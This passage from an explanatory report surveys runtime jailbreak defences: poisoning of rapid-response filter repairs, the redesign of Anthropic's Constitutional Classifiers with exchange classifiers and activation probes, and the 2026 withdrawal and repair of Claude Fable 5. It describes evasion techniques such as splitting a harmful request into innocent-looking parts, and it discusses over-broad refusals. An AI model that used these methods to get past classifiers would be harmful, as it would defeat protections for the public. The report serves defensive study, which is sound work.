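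Frequent updates can also make a system refuse more harmless work. Le and colleagues took 14 rules that their system had written from 11 harmful tasks and applied them to harmless tasks. The share of harmless tasks that the model refused rose from 0% to 5.1%. Letting the system keep learning during the harmless tasks lowered the model's performance further. Some legitimate tasks include a step that looks harmful by itself, and when the judge mistook such a task for an attack, the system wrote a rule that blocked similar tasks. Each false alarm may therefore produce a rule that causes more false alarms.

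Carefully chosen harmless examples can prevent much of this. For a new category such as gambling, Sangfor pairs requests for help with harmless questions on the same subject, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the whole subject. After that repair, the filter caught 98.9% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. After the role-play repair, it flagged 1.7% of harmless role-play, down from 67% before the updates began.

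A system that learns from attacks lets attackers supply some of its training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that tainting about 1% of the data for a Rapid Response repair could make the filter block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests. They argue that a repair system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist tampering at once. Generating variants adds to the problem because it multiplies the influence of bad examples as well as good ones.

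The human check that Sangfor keeps partly for this reason takes only two hours, less than 3% of the time an attack stays usable in the invented example. Other designers are removing such checks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers and adds them to its knowledge bases without human intervention. The system might learn of an attack before anyone tries it on the service, which would shorten the slowest part of the response. But it chooses datasets partly by their popularity, and a popular dataset can still contain tampered examples.

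## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Retraining a filter on examples of a new attack doesn't change its design. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also redesigned its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It changed what the classifiers read and how it decides which exchanges need a closer look. It published test results for each design.

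### From a written list to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution about Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the forbidden part covers obtaining, producing and delivering restricted agents, and the permitted part includes school chemistry, common medicines and batteries.

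The team turns the list into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests that cover the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that got in by accident.
3. Automatic tools translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The team trains two classifiers on the result, together with a stock of ordinary harmless text.

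The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In a test of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the system stopped the answer too late about 1% of the time.

The operator changes what the system blocks by editing the list, generating new data and retraining. Sharma and colleagues did this when they replaced a list covering all four kinds of weapon with one covering only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the list and retraining took several weeks and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

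The permitted part of the list also helps the system catch attacks. Adding examples made from it improved robustness by more than 40%, although the training data already included other harmless text. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms down, so it misses more attacks.

### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a single method that would get a Claude model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to deploy.

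The team focused on universal jailbreaks because a complicated project needs many correct answers. In their simplified model, a novice has a 95% chance of completing each step with full instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. If the classifiers let full instructions through 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, the chance of completing each step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. The chance of completing ten steps then falls from about 60% to about 7%. Real attackers can retry a failed step or ask about it, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

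A later version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted subjects. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also blocked over 95% of attempts using techniques left out of its training data. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not this version, so the low refusal rate and the strongest evidence of robustness come from different systems.

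Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the testers' prompts to compare the layers of defence. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% against one with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% once both prototype classifiers were added. These results strongly favour the runtime layer, but they somewhat understate the value of safety training, because the testers had often reworded the questions to sound innocent, which left the model less to refuse.

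Anthropic then opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout. An automatic grader also told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which would be hard for a real attacker to find out.

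### Judging the answer together with the request

Later testing showed that each classifier checked only part of the exchange, so an attacker could evade them by making the request and the answer look harmless separately. The disguise also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

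*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began its redesign by replacing both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then keeps checking the answer in that context as the model writes. The team used their existing kind of input classifier and gave it the answer to read as well, without training it specially for this. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often as before, but the classifiers took 50% more compute to run because a larger model now read every answer.

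### A cheap first stage

To reduce the amount of computing needed, the team put a smaller classifier before the larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one, which makes the final decision. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little more computing instead of causing a refusal, so the operator can set a very low threshold for flagging exchanges.

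If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about a third of a unit. The average is then 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. Together with a newer, more efficient large classifier and other engineering changes, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so further savings had to come from there.

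No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for this two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### Reading the model's activations

In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. At each token *t*, it calculates

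p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, taken from every layer of the model. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant offset. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, and adds b. The function σ turns this total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Training adjusts only W and b, not the guarded model.

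The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the version with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

A single unusual token can produce a high total in harmless text, so the team smooths the totals. If z_t is the total before σ is applied, training uses its average over 16 tokens:

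z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose the system acts when this average exceeds 2. If one token has a total of 10 and the other fifteen each have −1, the average is about −0.3 and the system does not act. If sixteen tokens in a row each have a total of 3, the average is 3 and the system acts. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

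Another adjustment deals with the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards rating that shared opening 50% likely to be harmful. The team instead gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with little penalty, while training heavily penalises a high harm rating on a harmless exchange.

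With both adjustments, the probe missed few attacks in a collection of about 7,000 exchanges from human testers and nearly matched the larger classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier made fairly different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's.

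An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that a probe could do about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. It also warned that in a two-stage system, an attacker who fools the first stage never has to face the second. The attacks in that study had targeted other classifiers, so the final system still needed testers who attacked it directly.

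### What the redesign achieved

Those testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four designs, starting with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses | Testers' queries | Weaknesses per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
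|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the three later designs. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses in the exchange classifier and about four in the final system, so the actual counts of two and one could be partly luck. Together, the later designs had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. But this comparison is also rough, because Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the rewards and half of the questions.

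The saving in compute is much clearer. The exchange classifier uses about 40 times as much compute as the final system, and the rebuilt first design uses about 29 times as much. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The company also describes the 0.05% refusal rate, measured over a month of traffic, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the two figures come from different samples of traffic, and the rebuilt first design refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

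### When new examples are not enough

The exchange classifier is a good example of a repair that depended on design. The team gave an existing kind of classifier both halves of the exchange, and it caught attacks that the separate classifiers had missed. Extra training examples could have helped the separate classifiers recognise particular disguises, but each would still have lacked any evidence that was only in the other half.

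Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of the weaknesses these government bodies found. Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

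Google DeepMind had a comparable problem with the probes it uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they instead made the probe use its highest-scoring tokens rather than an average, which can hide a short harmful passage. They still needed varied training data to handle other changes in the input, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

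Even reading the whole exchange may not be enough for a classifier to stop an attack. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, but does not state which version. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

A runtime defence can therefore be quick to retrain but slow to redesign. Sangfor retrains its guardrail on a new threat within a day, but Anthropic published its redesign a year after the first system. That interval is closer to the schedule for a new model than to the weekly refresh in the hypothetical timeline. Until a redesign is ready, an operator facing this kind of attack has to rely on patches, account bans and the model's own refusals.

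### What the probe takes from pretraining

An operator can retrain a probe quickly because the guarded model has already learned most of what the probe needs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) offers evidence that much of this learning happens in pretraining. Tsatsos trained probes on four open base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models that developers had post-trained from the same base.

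The probes worked almost as well on the later models as on the base models, and sometimes better, with AUC changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. This was true even though post-training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees. The base models must already have represented the difference between the two kinds of request, since the probes detected it in them.

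The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones less reliably than these figures suggest. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos tested plainly worded requests, not jailbreaks, so his results do not show that a base model still represents a request as harmful when the harm is disguised.

Anthropic's separate classifiers also depend on pretraining. When Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from different versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the version that had only been pretrained worked best. They think assistant training had taught the other versions a different idea of harm, such as treating any discussion of explosives as dangerous, which conflicted with the list defining harm for the classifiers. Larger models also made more robust classifiers from the same training data.

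A probe may work against new forms of attack because a model usually has to work out what a disguised request means before it can give a useful answer. Signs of the harmful subject should therefore appear in the model's activations even if the text looks innocent. A smaller external classifier might fail to decode the request. Anthropic also argues that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer. But the activations could represent the subject in a form that a particular probe doesn't detect, and the operator would then have to retrain the probe on examples of the new attack.

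Retraining a probe can't add knowledge that the guarded model lacks, so filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data might also weaken a probe for that subject. None of these studies tested probes on a filtered model.

A new pretraining run also changes the model's activations, so a developer who replaces the base model will probably need to train a new probe. An external classifier takes only text as input, so it can guard the new model from the first day.

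## Claude Fable 5, withdrawn and redeployed in 2026

Anthropic used the same two-stage design, a probe backed by a larger classifier, to stop people using Claude Fable 5 for hacking. It released the model on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls after learning of a way to bypass the safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Nothing in Anthropic's published account suggests it retrained the model itself.

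### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic had restricted its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. With Fable 5, it tried to offer similar abilities to everyone. Anthropic explained at the launch that the model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fires, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A false alarm therefore usually results in a weaker answer rather than no answer, which makes it easier to justify classifiers that fire often.

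Tests in Anthropic's system card show how much capability Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers restrict. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without those classifiers, wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of its attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in these tests.

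For hacking, the classifiers account for nearly all the difference between the public product and the restricted one. This lets Anthropic run both products on one set of weights and give more people access without retraining. But anyone who gets past the classifiers can use the abilities of Mythos 5, except where the model itself refuses. Filtering hacking out of the pretraining data would have reduced that risk, but it would also have made Mythos 5 less useful to defenders.

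### What each layer contributed

Anthropic describes three main layers of protection: training the model to decline, running classifiers during use, and analysing patterns of misuse afterwards. The best evidence on the first two comes from an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 not trained to refuse. It had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and it could go back and try again whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers to block hacking. It completed 73% with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

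Training the model to refuse evidently did little against this attacker, although many of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the model may never have been meant to refuse them all. Training mattered much more for ordinary harmful requests. Across 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.1% of the time, and Fable 5 with its classifiers running did so 96.9% of the time. The new classifiers made no noticeable difference to these results because they cover only a few subjects.

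For the third layer, Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days so it can investigate attacks spread over many requests. It gives no figures for how many attacks it finds this way. Anthropic learned of the bypass that led to the suspension because Amazon reported it.

Outside testers had found weaknesses before the release. The UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier method and then used Opus 4.8, behind very similar safeguards, to exploit a Firefox flaw.

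The launch post also cites a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work. According to the system card, that public contest tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The private contest on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful, and participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

After the launch, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. An outside study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged each apparent success. Both tested models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and adaptive attackers accounted for most of the successes.

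### What prompted the directive

Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. The Decoder, citing other outlets, reports that executives from other technology companies also raised concerns, and that the White House acted after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily.

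The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood the problem to be a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

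Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds to the first statement that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the research. In her view, the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and AI models need to be able to help with such work.

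The bypass barely looked like an attack, since programmers make such requests every day. The dispute was about whether the answer was harmful. More recent jailbreak examples in the training data would not have settled the dispute, because someone still had to decide whether the model should find flaws in a stranger's code.

The government still had some reason to worry. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and a flaw in those safeguards two days after launch could have meant there were others. Anthropic also claimed in its statement that nobody had disclosed to it even a narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with the attack steps the UK institute had obtained before launch, unless "a harmful result" means damage outside a test.

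Critics objected to the procedure as well as the evidence. A person familiar with the matter told Axios it was a de facto licensing regime, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the eventual lifting of the order but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer.

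### The repair

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World.

Anthropic describes one technical change, a new classifier trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. New weights came only in September with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic presents as a new model.

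The 19 days are a poor guide to how fast the company can repair a classifier, because they include the government's review and the negotiations. Sangfor needs less than a day to retrain its guardrail. But when a response depends on official approval, its deployment time should include the review, which may take longer than the engineering.

The new classifier closed the reported gap and got the model back online, but it probably did little to reduce what attackers could learn. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

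### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, including universal ones eventually. If so, finding a jailbreak can't by itself be a reason to withdraw a model, and developers and governments need a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four measures. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

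| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

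The total score determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance if there is no quick fix or the jailbreak works together with another unfixed weakness, but they can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

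A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, even though it took little skill to use and anyone might have found it by accident. The rating then depends entirely on which other models the assessor tries and how well they do. Anthropic made that comparison for its own product, so a government would want to repeat it independently.

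The comparison also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since an attacker could use another. It works less well for judging the whole industry, because if every developer releases a model with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low.

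### The price of a wide safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas the redesigned weapons classifiers refused only 0.05% of traffic. The figures are not directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. The safeguards also affected some users more than others. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a biologist could lose much of the benefit of Fable 5 while a novelist saw no difference.

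In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was clearly the best model available. He was more critical of a safeguard against helping rivals build frontier models. Anthropic had planned to alter some requests and steer the model's answers without telling the user. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic switched to the visible fallback within 48 hours.

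The company has since narrowed the margin in stages. In August it began allowing most of the biology requests that the classifiers had been diverting, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that it still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's system card, the model may now search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though more than the less capable Claude Opus 5.

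The new rules even allow Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, so Anthropic now permits much of what it trained a classifier to block in June. Because a classifier enforced the rule, the company could tighten it within weeks to satisfy the government and relax it again once it understood the risk better.

Allowing more harmless work did not noticeably weaken the safeguards. Fable 5.1 resisted an updated version of the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, and by September Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for either model. However, the model itself did slightly worse without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). It gave harmless responses to 94.7% of ordinary harmful requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own app, both models scored about 99.5%.

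Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. Its most successful method split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the goal. In four sessions, the testers produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. Even so, a classifier on Fable 5.1 has no access to what a user does with the model's answers in another company's model, so catching this kind of attack would require monitoring across services or a model that recognises the purpose from very little evidence.
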